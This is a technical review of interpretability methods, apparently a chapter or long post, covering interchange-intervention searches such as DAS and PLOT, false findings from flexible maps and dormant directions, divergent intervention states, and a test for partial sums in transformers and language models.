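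A swap between the first statement and the last should change the answer, so an inert site would pass only about a quarter of the tests in this bucket if the four positions are equally common. A classifier that used only the position selected unseen inputs with an IIA of 90%, and one that used autoencoder features reached 98%.

If a classifier can predict the groups of unseen inputs, the boundary between the groups is regular, but the network may not change its method there. For example, a classifier could learn "z is between 3 and 7" and predict the groups of the contaminated site perfectly. At layer 7 of the adding network, the classifier would be most useful for finding what the inputs assigned to x + y have in common. If they share similar values of z, the next step would be to test whether the site also carries z.

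## A recurrent network that adds four-bit numbers

Pîslar and colleagues could not know in advance which layer of GPT-2 small should hold a partial sum, so they searched all twelve. The location of variables is easier to predict in a recurrent network that adds binary numbers, because the network reads the digits in order and passes information from one step to the next only through its state. Chang and colleagues used such a network to compare how fast and how accurately different search methods find the same variables. They published the study in May 2026 and revised it in October.

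### One sum, digit by digit

The algorithm is the school method of addition in base two. It adds the digits in a column, writes one digit of the answer and carries 1 if the total is 2 or more. Write Aᵢ and Bᵢ for the digits in column i, Cᵢ for the carry that comes in, and Dᵢ for the digit of the answer. Then C₀ = 0 and

Dᵢ = (Aᵢ + Bᵢ + Cᵢ) mod 2,  Cᵢ₊₁ = ⌊(Aᵢ + Bᵢ + Cᵢ)/2⌋.

For 6 + 3, or 0110 + 0011 in binary, the steps are:

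| Step | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | D₀ = 1 | C₁ = 0 |
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 | D₁ = 0 | C₂ = 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 2 | D₂ = 0 | C₃ = 1 |
| 3 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | D₃ = 1 | C₄ = 0 |

The answer is 01001, or 9. The last carry, C₄, is part of the answer, so the intermediate variables are C₁, C₂ and C₃.

With 5 + 1 as the source input, the three carries are 1, 0 and 0, the opposite of those in 6 + 3. Replacing C₁ alone changes the algorithm's answer from 9 to 11. Replacing only C₂ gives 5, and replacing only C₃ gives 1. Changing Cᵢ always adds or subtracts 2ⁱ, because the lower digits stay the same and the higher columns receive one carry more or less.

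### Where each carry has to be

The network is a gated recurrent unit, a standard design that learns how much of its old state to keep at each step. Its state has 8 numbers in one version and 16 in the other. At step i, the network reads Aᵢ and Bᵢ and updates its state to hᵢ. A linear readout then computes the digit Dᵢ from hᵢ. The last state also gives C₄. Both versions add all 256 pairs of four-bit numbers correctly.

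The natural place for C₁ is h₀, with C₂ in h₁ and C₃ in h₂. If a network makes no mistakes, these states must contain the information. Suppose two inputs with different values of C₁ produced the same h₀. Whenever their remaining columns agreed, the network would write the same higher digits for both. The correct higher digits differ, so h₀ must distinguish the two inputs.

This argument doesn't establish how the state encodes the carry, which matters because the readout takes D₀ from the same state. Swapping all of h₀ between the two example inputs copies the source's digit as well as its carry, so the network outputs 10 instead of 11. A successful test for C₁ requires a part of h₀ that changes the carry without changing the digit, and the network must also work correctly from an unfamiliar state. In a third of random pairs that change C₁, the swap should combine a digit of 1 with a carry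 of 1. This represents a total of 3, which occurs at later steps but not at the first, where the network adds only two digits.

Earlier work identified carries by inspecting networks. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) describes a network for addition in base 4 in which only one unit feeds back into the recurrent layer, and presumes that this unit holds the carry. In *Separation of Memory and Processing in Dual Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), a network for binary addition has one unit for the current carry and another for the previous one.

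*Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) contains an adder with a known mechanism and a proof that it works for all pairs of integers. One unit adds the two digits and the incoming carry, and another holds the new carry. The output unit subtracts twice the new carry from the total. Even this network would fail a test that swapped the carry unit's value everywhere it is used. At the first step of 6 + 3, the total is 1 and the new carry is 0. Setting the carry unit to 1 gives the next step the intended carry but turns the current digit into 1 − 2 = −1. To test for C₁, the experimenter has to replace the carry only on its connection to the next step.

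Transformers that receive all the digits at once don't have to work through the columns in this order. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) reports that small transformers work from left to right, finding the carries of single columns and combining them.

### How PLOT searches

DAS trains a separate rotation for each combination of carry, state and subspace size. PLOT (Progressive Localization via Optimal Transport) first uses low-compute swaps to choose where to search.

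For each pair of inputs, Chang and colleagues first swap each carry in the algorithm and each whole state in the network, and record how the output changes. In the example, swapping C₁ raises D₁ by 1 and changes nothing else, while swapping h₀ raises D₁ by 1 and lowers D₀ by 1. The changes over many pairs form a long list of numbers for each carry and each state, called its *effect signature*.

A single pair of inputs can be misleading: in the example, swapping h₂ gives 5, the target for C₂, although the expected state for C₂ is h₁. Such coincidences matter less over many pairs. Across all pairs of inputs, the outputs from swapping a carry and swapping its expected state differ by half a bit on average, because they can differ only in the digit read from that state. The average difference is larger for every other combination of carry and state. In the May version, Chang and colleagues used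 3,328 pairs for this stage.

The next step matches carries to states by *optimal transport*, the problem of moving goods from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Each of the three carries starts with a third of the goods, and each of the four states must receive a quarter. The cost of moving one unit of goods is the squared distance between the two effect signatures. With uᵢ for the signature of carry i, vⱼ for that of state j, and Πᵢⱼ for the amount moved between them, the task is to minimise

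Σ Πᵢⱼ ‖uᵢ − vⱼ‖².

One permitted plan moves 1/4 from each carry to its expected state and the remaining 1/12 to h₃. The largest entry in each row of Π then shows where to look for that row's carry. In practice, PLOT also penalizes concentrated plans, which makes the problem quick to solve. *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (Felekis, Zennaro and colleagues, 2024) had already used optimal transport to relate two explicit causal models.

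Requiring every site to receive goods causes trouble when most sites are irrelevant. Chang and colleagues also searched the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B for two variables in a multiple-choice task. For one of them, the position of the correct answer, ordinary transport selected layer 6 with every seed, and swaps there never gave the right result. In the October version, a variant that lets layers stay empty selected layer 17 or 19, and swapping the whole layer gave the right result 69% to 78% of the time.

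After PLOT chooses a state, it repeats the matching inside that state. The candidate sites are now single units and pairs of units, or groups of principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Finding principal components requires no training against the algorithm's answers.

PLOT then uses a separate set of pairs to calibrate the intervention. It keeps the K best-matched sites, gives them weights wⱼ that sum to 1, and chooses a strength λ. The state h on the base input becomes

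h + λ Σ wⱼ Wⱼ Wⱼᵀ(h′ − h),

where h′ is the state on the source input and the columns of Wⱼ are the directions that make up site j. With one site and λ = 1, this is an ordinary swap. A larger λ can push the site past its source value. In one run on the paired-equality task, the calibrated intervention for one of the two comparisons moved a single unit by 7.4 times the difference between base and source.

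Yes-or-no variables can tolerate an exaggerated change, because a network may treat an exaggerated "yes" like any other. Doubling the change in a partial sum would produce the wrong number, such as 9 when S should rise from 5 to 7. Good results on carries therefore don't guarantee that the same calibration would work for x + y.

The last step is to test the calibrated intervention on held-out pairs. Each input is the base for 26 sources. Eight of these flip one digit, and the other 18 are chosen to change a particular carry. This design follows *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that includes carries in language models.

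### Accuracy and running time

These are the May results for the 16-dimensional network, with means and standard deviations over ten random seeds. The reported IIA gives equal weight to pairs that change the carry and pairs that don't. The last column shows the lowest possible score on the pairs that change the carry, calculated from the reported IIA by assuming a perfect score on the other pairs.

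| Method | IIA | Seconds | Minimum accuracy when the carry changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLOT on units | 0.832 ± 0.027 | 33.5 | 66% |
| PLOT on principal components | 0.941 ± 0.028 | 32.4 | 88% |
| DAS guided by PLOT | 0.974 ± 0.013 | 64.2 | 95% |
| Full DAS | 0.984 ± 0.009 | 210.5 | 97% |

The October revision uses five seeds and reaches similar conclusions. The best version without learned rotations has an IIA of 0.936 ± 0.028, two stages work better than one, and guided DAS matches full DAS while running about 3.6 times faster.

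Principal components scored 11 percentage points higher than single units in May with almost the same compute, so the network probably spreads its carries over several units. Guided DAS scored within one point of full DAS. If the runs from the ten seeds are independent, that gap is about twice its standard error, so full DAS may be slightly better.

The size of the speed-up depends mostly on the search grid. In the May version, full DAS trains 60 rotations, one for each combination of three carries, four states and five subspace sizes. Guided DAS tries only one state per carry, so it trains 15. If every rotation takes equally long, guidance can make the search at most four times faster, and the matching takes some of the time saved. Assigning each carry to its expected state by hand would save just as much.

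Guidance is more useful when researchers don't know where in the network to search. For Gemma-2-2B in the May version, full DAS took 13,108 seconds and guided DAS took 1,149, both with an IIA of about 0.931. On the paired-equality task, PLOT reached 0.991 in 4.4 seconds without DAS, which took 131 seconds to reach 0.995.

The contribution of optimal transport itself is less clear. In October, Chang and colleagues replaced it on the Gemma task with a simpler method that scores each site by its IIA on the fitting pairs, and this reached 0.853 ± 0.016. Transport reached 0.833 ± 0.052 with the default effect signatures and 0.862 ± 0.017 with another kind, so the choice of matching method made little difference. Searching in stages mattered more, since a single-stage search with the default signatures and the network's own units scored only 0.596 ± 0.278.

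### The floor for a yes-or-no value

A carry is much easier than a sum to match by doing nothing. If a carry equals 1 with probability p, two random inputs have the same carry with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

For random four-bit numbers, p is 1/4 for C₁, 3/8 for C₂ and 7/16 for C₃. An inert site therefore scores 62.5%, 53.1% and 50.8% respectively, compared with a floor of 6.7% for the sum of two decimal digits. These floors would have been higher on the May test set. Of its 1,664 pairs, 1,247 leave C₁ unchanged, so an inert site would score 74.9% on C₁, and it would average 66.2% over the three carries.

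Chang and colleagues avoid this dependence on the mix of pairs by scoring changed and unchanged pairs separately and averaging the two scores. An inert site gets 0% on the changed pairs and 100% on the unchanged ones, so the baseline is 0.5. An IIA of 0.936 is 87% of the way from that baseline to a perfect score.

For a sum, we could remove the floor by dropping the pairs that leave the sum unchanged. If we did the same for a carry, every remaining pair would flip it, so an intervention that flipped the carry regardless of the source would pass them all. We need the unchanged pairs to detect such an intervention.

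Lucky guesses are otherwise rare in this test, because all five output bits must be right, and a random output has a 1 in 32 chance of that. By contrast, *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) describes a carry in decimal addition by two candidate answers, the sum with the carry and the sum without it. A random choice between those is right half the time.

A site can score near 0.5 even if it contains the carry. On random pairs, swapping all of h₀, which must contain the carry, gives the correct output for C₁ in 33% of the pairs that change C₁ and 60% of those that don't. The average is 0.467, below the score of an inert site. The swap fails because it also replaces D₀.

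### A search with something to find

The binary addition experiment measures how quickly and accurately a search finds a good location in the network when one exists. For every carry tested, full DAS finds a place where swaps nearly always work. The experiment includes no variable that the network doesn't compute, so it doesn't measure how often PLOT would wrongly report one.

The matching step must distribute all of each variable's weight among the sites, even in the variant that lets sites stay empty. A variable that the network never computes would therefore still get a best match, and only the calibration and the held-out swaps could reject it.

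The score a perfect search would reach is also unknown. Full DAS may miss 1.6% because its training falls short, or because no linear subspace in the trained network fully separates the carry from the digit. A network with handwritten weights could distinguish these explanations, since its author would know whether such a subspace exists.

Chang and colleagues caution that a high IIA does not establish an exact abstraction. The network has 256 possible inputs, so a computer could provide much of the missing evidence by testing all 65,536 ordered pairs of inputs for each carry, along with joint swaps of several carries.

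As with the stored inputs in the three-number sum, passing would still not show when the network computes the carry, because Muratore and Mathis point out that IIA uses only the algorithm's answer. If h₀ held the total A₀ + B₀ along one direction and D₀ along another, and the network computed the carry at the next step by checking whether the total is 2, swapping the total would pass every test for C₁.

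## When a flexible search finds a variable the network does not compute

The binary addition experiment could not show how easily a search reports a variable that the network does not compute. The risk of this error depends largely on how freely the search may transform a layer's activations before swapping any of them.

### A product that the network never computes

Suppose a layer stores x, y and z in separate units, and later layers compute (x + y)·z. No linear swap in this layer has the same effect as replacing x·z, but a nonlinear swap does. Instead of (x, y, z), describe the layer by the three numbers

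(p, y, z), where p = x·z.

This description loses no information as long as z is not 0, because x = p/z. To swap p, the experimenter converts both states to the new description, replaces the base's p with the source's, and converts the result back.

With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), the base's description changes from (3, 2, 3) to (24, 2, 3). Converting back gives x = 24/3 = 8, so the layer becomes (8, 2, 3) and the output is (8 + 2)·3 = 30. The product-first algorithm predicts the same number, 4·6 + 2·3. The two agree on every pair with nonzero z, because

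(x′z′/z + y)·z = x′z′ + yz.

The test for x·z therefore has an IIA of 100% even though the network adds first and never computes x·z. The experimenter's map did the multiplication before the intervention and a division after it.

### Any algorithm fits if the map is unrestricted

Sutter and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They allow any reversible map from a layer's activations to new coordinates, and give each variable of the algorithm its own coordinates. DAS is the special case in which the map is a rotation. They show that any algorithm for a task matches any network under all swaps between real inputs, given five assumptions:

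- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs leave different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network is large enough to give each variable its own unit, in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer.
- The network answers correctly on ordinary inputs.

The proof makes every coordinate identify the whole input. For example, the state for (1, 2, 3) could become (0.123, 0.123, 0.123), and the state for (4, 5, 6) could become (0.456, 0.456, 0.456). The first coordinate can then stand for x·z, because its digits give both x and z. Replacing the first state's first coordinate with the second's gives (0.456, 0.123, 0.123).

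No input produces this combination, so we can choose which state of the layer it corresponds to. The combination identifies both inputs, so we can work out the algorithm's answer, 30. We pick an unused state that leads to 30, such as (7.5, 2.5, 3), and define the map to send the combination there. We never run out of unused states, because a state that clearly favours one answer still leads to that answer after small changes. Each answer therefore has uncountably many states, while the inputs and swaps use only countably many. The full proof repeats this step layer by layer.

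Such a map is a lookup table, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem guarantees that the map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data.

Two of the assumptions can fail in small arithmetic networks. First, the network may be unable to output the target. If x·z is 16 in the source and y·z is 3 in the base, the product-first target is 19. No digits give (x + y)·z = 19, because 19 is prime and x + y is at most 18, so a network that could only output answers to digit problems could not output 19. Second, activations may not be distinct. The sum-first network breaks this assumption, so no map can raise its score for x·z above 9.4%. Even a flexible map can only build a variable from information that the layer still contains. This limit offers little protection against flexible maps in transformers, at least before training. Sutter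 and colleagues prove that transformers with random real-valued weights almost surely keep all inputs distinct.

### Perfect scores on networks that cannot do the task

To see whether such maps can be learned, Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks of varying depth and width as maps. They began with the paired-equality task and a three-layer network with 16 units per layer. The IIA for the two comparisons fell substantially in the third layer with rotations, but was close to perfect in every layer with nonlinear maps. The nonlinear maps therefore removed the pattern that had seemed to show where the network stored the comparisons. On a network with random weights, the most complex map achieved an IIA above 80%.

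One variable, the identity of the first object, scored around 50% with every kind of map. The layers seem to encode this object, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small to extract it.

They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model must supply the recipient's name. The algorithm's one intermediate variable records the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but nonlinear maps also aligned the algorithm with the models of 31 million and 70 million parameters. With random weights, models of every size reached an IIA of 100%, and the two smaller models had a lower IIA after training.

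The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA before training began and throughout training. Rotations reached near-perfect IIA only in the fully trained model.

A network that fails the task can still pass the test because the map can send each swapped combination to a state that produces the right name, as long as the network is able to output that name. But when base and source are the same input, the swap leaves the state unchanged under any map, and the network gives its ordinary answer. Including such pairs in the test and scoring them separately would identify a network that cannot do the task, but not one that does it in a different way, like the network that stores x, y and z.

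### A partial sum made from two unrelated units

Restricting the search to rotations rules out the recoded product, but rotations can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how a swap can combine a direction that varies with a variable and a direction that affects the output, even if the network never connects the two.

Take a network for x + y + z with three hidden units. Unit u holds S = x + y, but nothing reads it. Unit w is 0 on every input, although the output unit would respond to it. Unit t holds the total. The output is

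t + 2w.

The layer (u, w, t) is (5, 0, 9) on the base (2, 3, 4) and (7, 0, 14) on the source (6, 1, 7). Replacing the base value at a site for S with the source value should change the output from 9 to 11.

| What the experimenter swaps | Layer after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| u | (7, 0, 9) | 9 |
| w | (5, 0, 9) | 9 |
| u and w together | (7, 0, 9) | 9 |
| the diagonal (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (6, 1, 9) | 11 |
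| the other diagonal (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (6, −1, 9) | 7 |

The swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds half the change in S to each of the two units, u and w. Although the output does not depend on u, it doubles the change in w, so it always changes by exactly as much as S. The test for S therefore has an IIA of 100% on all million pairs of digit inputs.

Makelov and colleagues call a direction like u *disconnected* and a direction like w *dormant*. Equivalently, they describe both diagonals as carrying S to the output with equal and opposite effects. These effects cancel in ordinary runs, but not when only one diagonal is swapped. This suggests swapping the whole plane that contains the direction as a simple check. In this example, doing so returns the output to 9.

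The feed-forward blocks of a transformer provide many disconnected directions. In GPT-2, a block's hidden layer is four times as wide as its output, so at least three quarters of the hidden layer's dimensions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues argue that a misleading direction probably exists in every such block that lies between two components exchanging a feature. They report one in GPT-2 small, on a task like the one with names. The direction, found with DAS, seemed to encode a name's position, but the block containing it contributes little to the task.

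They report the same effect in factual recall, where they also show that swapping one direction is roughly equivalent to a small edit of the weights. This could explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that do not appear to store it. They do not reject subspace swaps altogether. On the names task, they found a direction in the residual stream that they consider faithful, and they supported this with further experiments on the model's components.

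### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". In their view, such directions reflect how the network's representations are arranged. Nothing restricts a layer's natural variation to the dimensions that later layers use, so even a good direction will usually include some dimensions that they ignore.

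They support this with Makelov and colleagues' toy network, which copies a number x. Its hidden layer is (x, 0, x) and its output weights are 0, 2 and 1, so the third unit carries x to the output. Makelov and colleagues test a direction by keeping only the part that affects the next layer and checking whether the effect remains. For the third unit, that part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). With base 1 and source 5, swapping the third unit gives an output of 5, but swapping along that part gives only 1.8. The test therefore rejects the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider correct.

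By the same calculation, the misleading diagonal gives 2.6. It keeps two fifths of its effect while the correct direction keeps one fifth, so the test wrongly ranks the diagonal higher. These figures depend on using a vector shorter than length one. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the vector, and claim that this makes the problem worse. But rescaling turns both vectors into (0, 2, 1)/√5, and swapping along that direction gives 5. The toy network has one output and so reads only one direction, which means it cannot show whether the rescaled test works. A GPT-2 block has 768 outputs, so the test could separate good directions from bad ones there.

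Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from language models. In the feed-forward blocks, the directions for name position had an IIA of 0% to 4.2%, although GPT-2 completed 91.6% of the sentences correctly. Makelov and colleagues measured how much the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one fell. That preference can halve without changing the answer, for instance when the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. One direction reduced the preference by 46.7% but had an IIA of 4.2%. In Wu and colleagues' own experiments, the best direction scored 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward blocks.

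The factual recall experiment has a different weakness. It fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, and an algorithm that just returns the source's answer fits one pair perfectly. A direction fitted this way would probably fail on other facts.

These objections leave little evidence that the problem is common when researchers measure IIA on held-out pairs. They don't affect the three-unit network, where the diagonal scores 100% and the disagreement is about what that score means. Editing the layer along the diagonal changes the answer as a new partial sum would, but w is 0 in every ordinary run, so it cannot explain why any two ordinary answers differ. A researcher who reports that the network uses S at this site to add is therefore wrong.

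The two sides have since overlapped, as Geiger, who signed the reply, also co-wrote the 2024 conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper. Christopher Potts, who also signed the reply, co-wrote a 2025 study that turns the argument over the word "illusion" into a question researchers can investigate by measurement.

### States that no input produces

That study, *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025), examines whether an intervention leaves a network in a state that could arise naturally. The swap in the three-unit network doesn't, because it sets w to 1, a value no input produces. Grant and colleagues call such states *divergent*, and point out that any change along a dormant direction is divergent by definition.

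Divergence is common for a simple geometric reason. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of its rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its highest point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that for any shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes, some such combination falls outside the shape. They also measured divergence for three common methods, including Boundless DAS, and in each case the states after intervention differed from natural states more than natural states differed from one another.

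A divergent state can be harmless, for example when later layers do not use the unusual part or use only its sign. It is a problem when it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. They built a small classifier with three units that pass on only positive values, and pushed examples of class B towards class A by adding the average difference between the classes. One example changed class only because the third unit became active, which it never does for natural inputs. An intervention can also look harmless in one context and change the answer in another.

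When they moved the altered state to the nearest mixture of natural class A states, the change of class disappeared, and they take this as confirmation that divergence had caused the change. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the nearest mixture is the midpoint between the two natural A states, and the network does not assign that midpoint to class A either. The same correction also cancels the change in their other example, where the only unit that had switched on was one that natural inputs use.

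Grant and colleagues stress that whether an unreachable state does harm depends on the claim being tested. In the product-first network, for example, swapping units a and b between the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) leaves z = 6 in one pair of units and z = 3 in the other. No input could produce this state, but the swap correctly shows that the network multiplies before it adds.

The swap for x + y gives (7, 1, 8, 2), the same layer that the input (4, 5, 3) produces. This natural-looking state supports the false conclusion that the network adds first. Over all pairs of digit inputs, the informative swap produces an unnatural state 90% of the time, and the misleading swap does so 58% of the time.

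### Pulling swaps back towards natural states

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty while DAS learns its rotation. For each swap, they collect natural states in which the algorithm's variables have the values that the swap should produce, and average them. With h* for this average and ĥ for the state after the swap, the training loss becomes

L(DAS) + ε · ½[‖ĥ − h*‖² − cos(ĥ, h*)],

where cos measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction and ε sets the strength of the penalty.

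In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small ε reduced divergence without lowering IIA. Grant and colleagues also built an artificial layer with ten classes and trained rotations with either the usual loss or a version of the penalty alone. They measured divergence as the work needed to move one cloud of points onto the other. The usual loss gave a divergence of 0.032 and an IIA of 99.7%, and the penalty gave 0.007 and 99.9%.

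Rotations trained with the penalty also worked better on groups of classes not used in their training. In a regression, divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variation in these transfer scores. Better transfer is a practical benefit, although it was shown only on simple artificial data. Grant and colleagues caution that the penalty reduces harmful and harmless divergence alike and does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive.

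In the three-unit network, the penalty would discourage the diagonal, as intended, because every natural state has w = 0. In the product-first network, it would favour the wrong account. For x + y = 9 and z = 3, the average natural layer is (7.5, 1.5, 7.5, 1.5), which gives the correct 27. For x·z = 24 and y·z = 6, only the inputs (8, 2, 3) and (4, 1, 6) qualify, and their average layer gives 33.75 instead of the correct 30. For x·z = 16 and y·z = 3, there is no natural state to average.

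### What the restraints catch and what they miss

Each restraint on a search removes some false findings, and several also remove true ones. The table applies four of these restraints to cases with known mechanisms. In the last case, which is new, a layer holds p = S + z² and q = z, and later steps compute (p − q²)·q. This network does add x and y first.

| Finding | True of the network? | Linear maps only | One dimension only | Held-out inputs | Swaps that leave the natural states |
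|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x·z from the proof's lookup table | No | Rejects | Keeps | Rejects | All that create a new combination |
| x·z recoded from stored x, y and z | No | Rejects | Keeps | Keeps | 64% |
| S along the diagonal of u and w | No | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | All that change S |
| S in the product-first network | No | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | 58% |
| x·z in the product-first network | Yes | Keeps | Rejects | Keeps | 90% |
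| S in the layer with S + z² and z | Yes | Rejects | Keeps | Keeps | None |

Allowing only linear maps excludes the recoded product, but it also excludes the partial sum S in the new layer. That layer's values (p, q) are (12, 3) on input (1, 2, 3) and (45, 6) on input (4, 5, 6). Swapping only p from the second run into the first gives (45 − 9)·3 = 108 instead of 27, and no other linear swap works on all pairs. A nonlinear map that first subtracts q² from p isolates S. A search over nonlinear maps can therefore find a variable the network computes or one it does not, and IIA doesn't distinguish the two.

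Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They suggest using linear maps when there is reason to think a network encodes its features linearly, and otherwise balancing a map's accuracy against its complexity. In Pythia, scores with linear maps roughly followed the model's progress on the task, which makes linear maps look more trustworthy. But these scores sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps. Researchers who used probes had a similar, unsettled debate about how complex a probe should be.

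Limiting the number of dimensions does not rule out any of the four false findings in the table, because each needs only one dimension. A limit can also hide a true finding, as it does with x·z in the product-first layer.

Testing on held-out inputs is a good way to catch memorised maps if those inputs differ enough from the ones used for fitting. In the names experiment, nonlinear maps worked on new test sentences but failed when training and test sentences had no names in common. For arithmetic, this means holding out whole values, for instance by fitting the map on digits 0 to 6 and testing it on 7 to 9. A false finding that follows a short formula will still pass this test. For example, the recoding p = x·z is correct for every nonzero z, including values not used to fit it.

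Running the same search on an untrained network shows whether the search can succeed on almost any network, as the eight-layer map did on Pythia. A low score on the untrained network does not rule out a false result after training. The recoded product works only if later layers compute (x + y)·z, so a search limited to simple formulas could fail on random weights and still falsely find x·z in the trained network.

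A more demanding control is a network that does the same task by a different, known method. Before trusting a search that finds x·z in a trained network, an experimenter could run it on the layer that only stores x, y and z. For a search that finds x + y, the control could be the product-first network. If the search also finds the variable in the control, finding it in the trained network is not evidence that the trained network computes it.

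## A test for partial sums checked on small transformers, then used on language models

Merin builds controls of this kind into a test for language models and checks each part of the test on cases with a known answer. The study is a November 2026 preprint by one independent researcher, who fixed the decision rules for most of the analyses before running them.

The test addresses a problem with probes. Researchers often treat a successful probe for a + b as evidence that a model has added a and b, but the probe may be reading copies of a and b and combining them itself. The 2021 argument against probes was that a network may never use a sum that a probe can read, but in this case the network may not even have computed the sum.

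### Copies of the question at the last token

To test whether copies reach the point where a model begins its answer, Merin took 77 school maths questions and made sets of ten prompts that differ only in the last digit of one number. Subtracting a set's average activations from each member's activations removes everything the ten prompts share. In the language model Ouro-1.4B, a probe trained on the resulting differences identified the digit at the last token of the prompt 92% to 97% of the time, against 10% for guessing. An ordinary probe, which uses one prompt at a time, identified it 15% to 23% of the time.

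Three other models showed a similar gap. The best ordinary probe across the three reached 52% after training on more than 45,000 questions. The digit is hard to read because changing it alters the activations only slightly, while the activations vary a great deal from question to question along the same directions, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a value is absent.

A successful probe is ambiguous too. When the prompt included an irrelevant sentence about park benches, probes at the last token could read both a number in that sentence and the colour of the benches. If irrelevant words get copied there, a and b probably do as well.

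### Four questions about a candidate value

The test first checks whether the activations hold more than copies of the input numbers. Because a linear probe can add stored numbers by itself, Merin mostly tests remainders, such as (a + b) mod 5.

If a layer stores only a and b, a linear probe gives each possible remainder c a score of the form

u_c(a) + v_c(b),

and the remainder with the highest score is its answer. Such a probe can't be right on every pair of digits. For any fixed a, both a + b and a + b + 1 run through all the remainders equally often as b varies, and the same holds for any fixed b. Added up over all pairs, the scores of the correct remainders therefore equal the scores of the remainders one higher, so the correct one cannot win every time. The accuracy a probe can reach from the digits alone is called the *copy ceiling*. A probe that beats it shows that the model has combined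 a and b in some way.

The next question is whether the combination changes when plus becomes minus. A layer that mixes a and b in a generic way, for instance by multiplying codes for the two digits, can make a + b and a − b equally readable. The problems therefore come in twin versions that differ only in the operation. After removing whatever the copies predict, the test measures how much of the remaining variance each candidate explains. Let D₊ be the share for a + b minus the share for a − b on plus problems, and D₋ the reverse on minus problems. Then

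I = (D₊ + D₋)/2.

If a layer favours sums whatever the problem asks, this raises D₊ and lowers D₋ by the same amount, so the preference cancels.

Merin judges the size of I by its ratio to N, the average share that the needed value explains. To see how high generic mixing can push this ratio, Merin measures it on 420 sets of synthetic activations that contain copies and one of several kinds of mixture but no computed value. The highest ratio was 0.19, which Merin multiplies by 1.5 and rounds up to get a threshold of 0.30. D₊ and D₋ must also both be positive.

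The study's last test checks whether the model uses the value, with a *clamp*, an interchange intervention on a subspace. To find the subspace, the study averages the activations for each value of a + b and takes the span of the differences between these averages. It then removes the directions that carry copies of the inputs, so that stored inputs aren't mistaken for a sum. The value counts as used if the clamp moves the answer at least 10 percentage points more often than a clamp on a random subspace does. It counts as unused if the upper end of the estimate for that difference is below 2 points, and results in between count as unclear.

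### A first version that missed a computed value

The first version of the operation test compared probe accuracies instead of shares of variance. Merin tried it on a task from *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024). The model has to find a = k ± b, where b = d₁ ± d₂ and all values are single digits. When Qwen2.5-7B writes b before a, it gets b right 91% of the time, so it must have b available just before that token. The operation test scored 0.017 there, below its threshold of 0.05, so it missed a value the model was about to write.

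The probes could not single out the sum, because four random functions of d₁ and d₂ were also readable with 99% to 100% accuracy. If a layer has a separate code for every pair of digits, a probe can read any function of the pair, so it reads the sum no better than the difference. The replacement uses shares of variance because they can still differ in such a layer.

The replacement passed two new controls, with ratios of 0.65 for a in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.48 for b in Mistral-7B. The second control was originally planned for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but that model answered too few problems correctly to count. After seeing this, Merin switched to Mistral-7B but did not change the test again.

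None of 420 fresh synthetic sets passed either. If these sets are representative of their kind, the false positive rate is probably below about 0.7%. But they cover only five ways of mixing the inputs, and activations in a real model may mix them in other ways.

### Small transformers with a value to find

Just before a model writes a value, that value is almost bound to have an effect. For a harder case, Merin trained five six-layer transformers to compute

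s = (x ± z) mod 23, then y = (T[s] + w) mod 23,

where T is a fixed, shuffled table of the numbers from 0 to 22. With x = 9, z = 20 and a plus sign, s is 29 − 23 = 6. If T[6] is 15 and w is 12, the answer is 27 − 23 = 4. The table prevents the network from simply adding x, z and w in another order. The network never writes s, and up to six filler tokens separate the first step from w.

DAS found s at the semicolon after x ± z, eight tokens before the answer. Swapping s there gave the predicted answer in 78% to 98% of pairs, while swapping x or z alone worked in at most 8%. If the layer had only stored x and z, those single-input swaps would have worked too.

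The clamp detected s at the semicolon in all five networks, moving the answer 60 to 98 percentage points more often than a random subspace did. It detected nothing in five control networks trained on T₁[x] + T₂[z] ± w, a task that never requires x ± z. This is good evidence that the clamp can find an unwritten value at a distance. But DAS and the clamp both swap linear subspaces at a single token, so they could both miss values such as the partial sum in the layer that holds S + z² and z.

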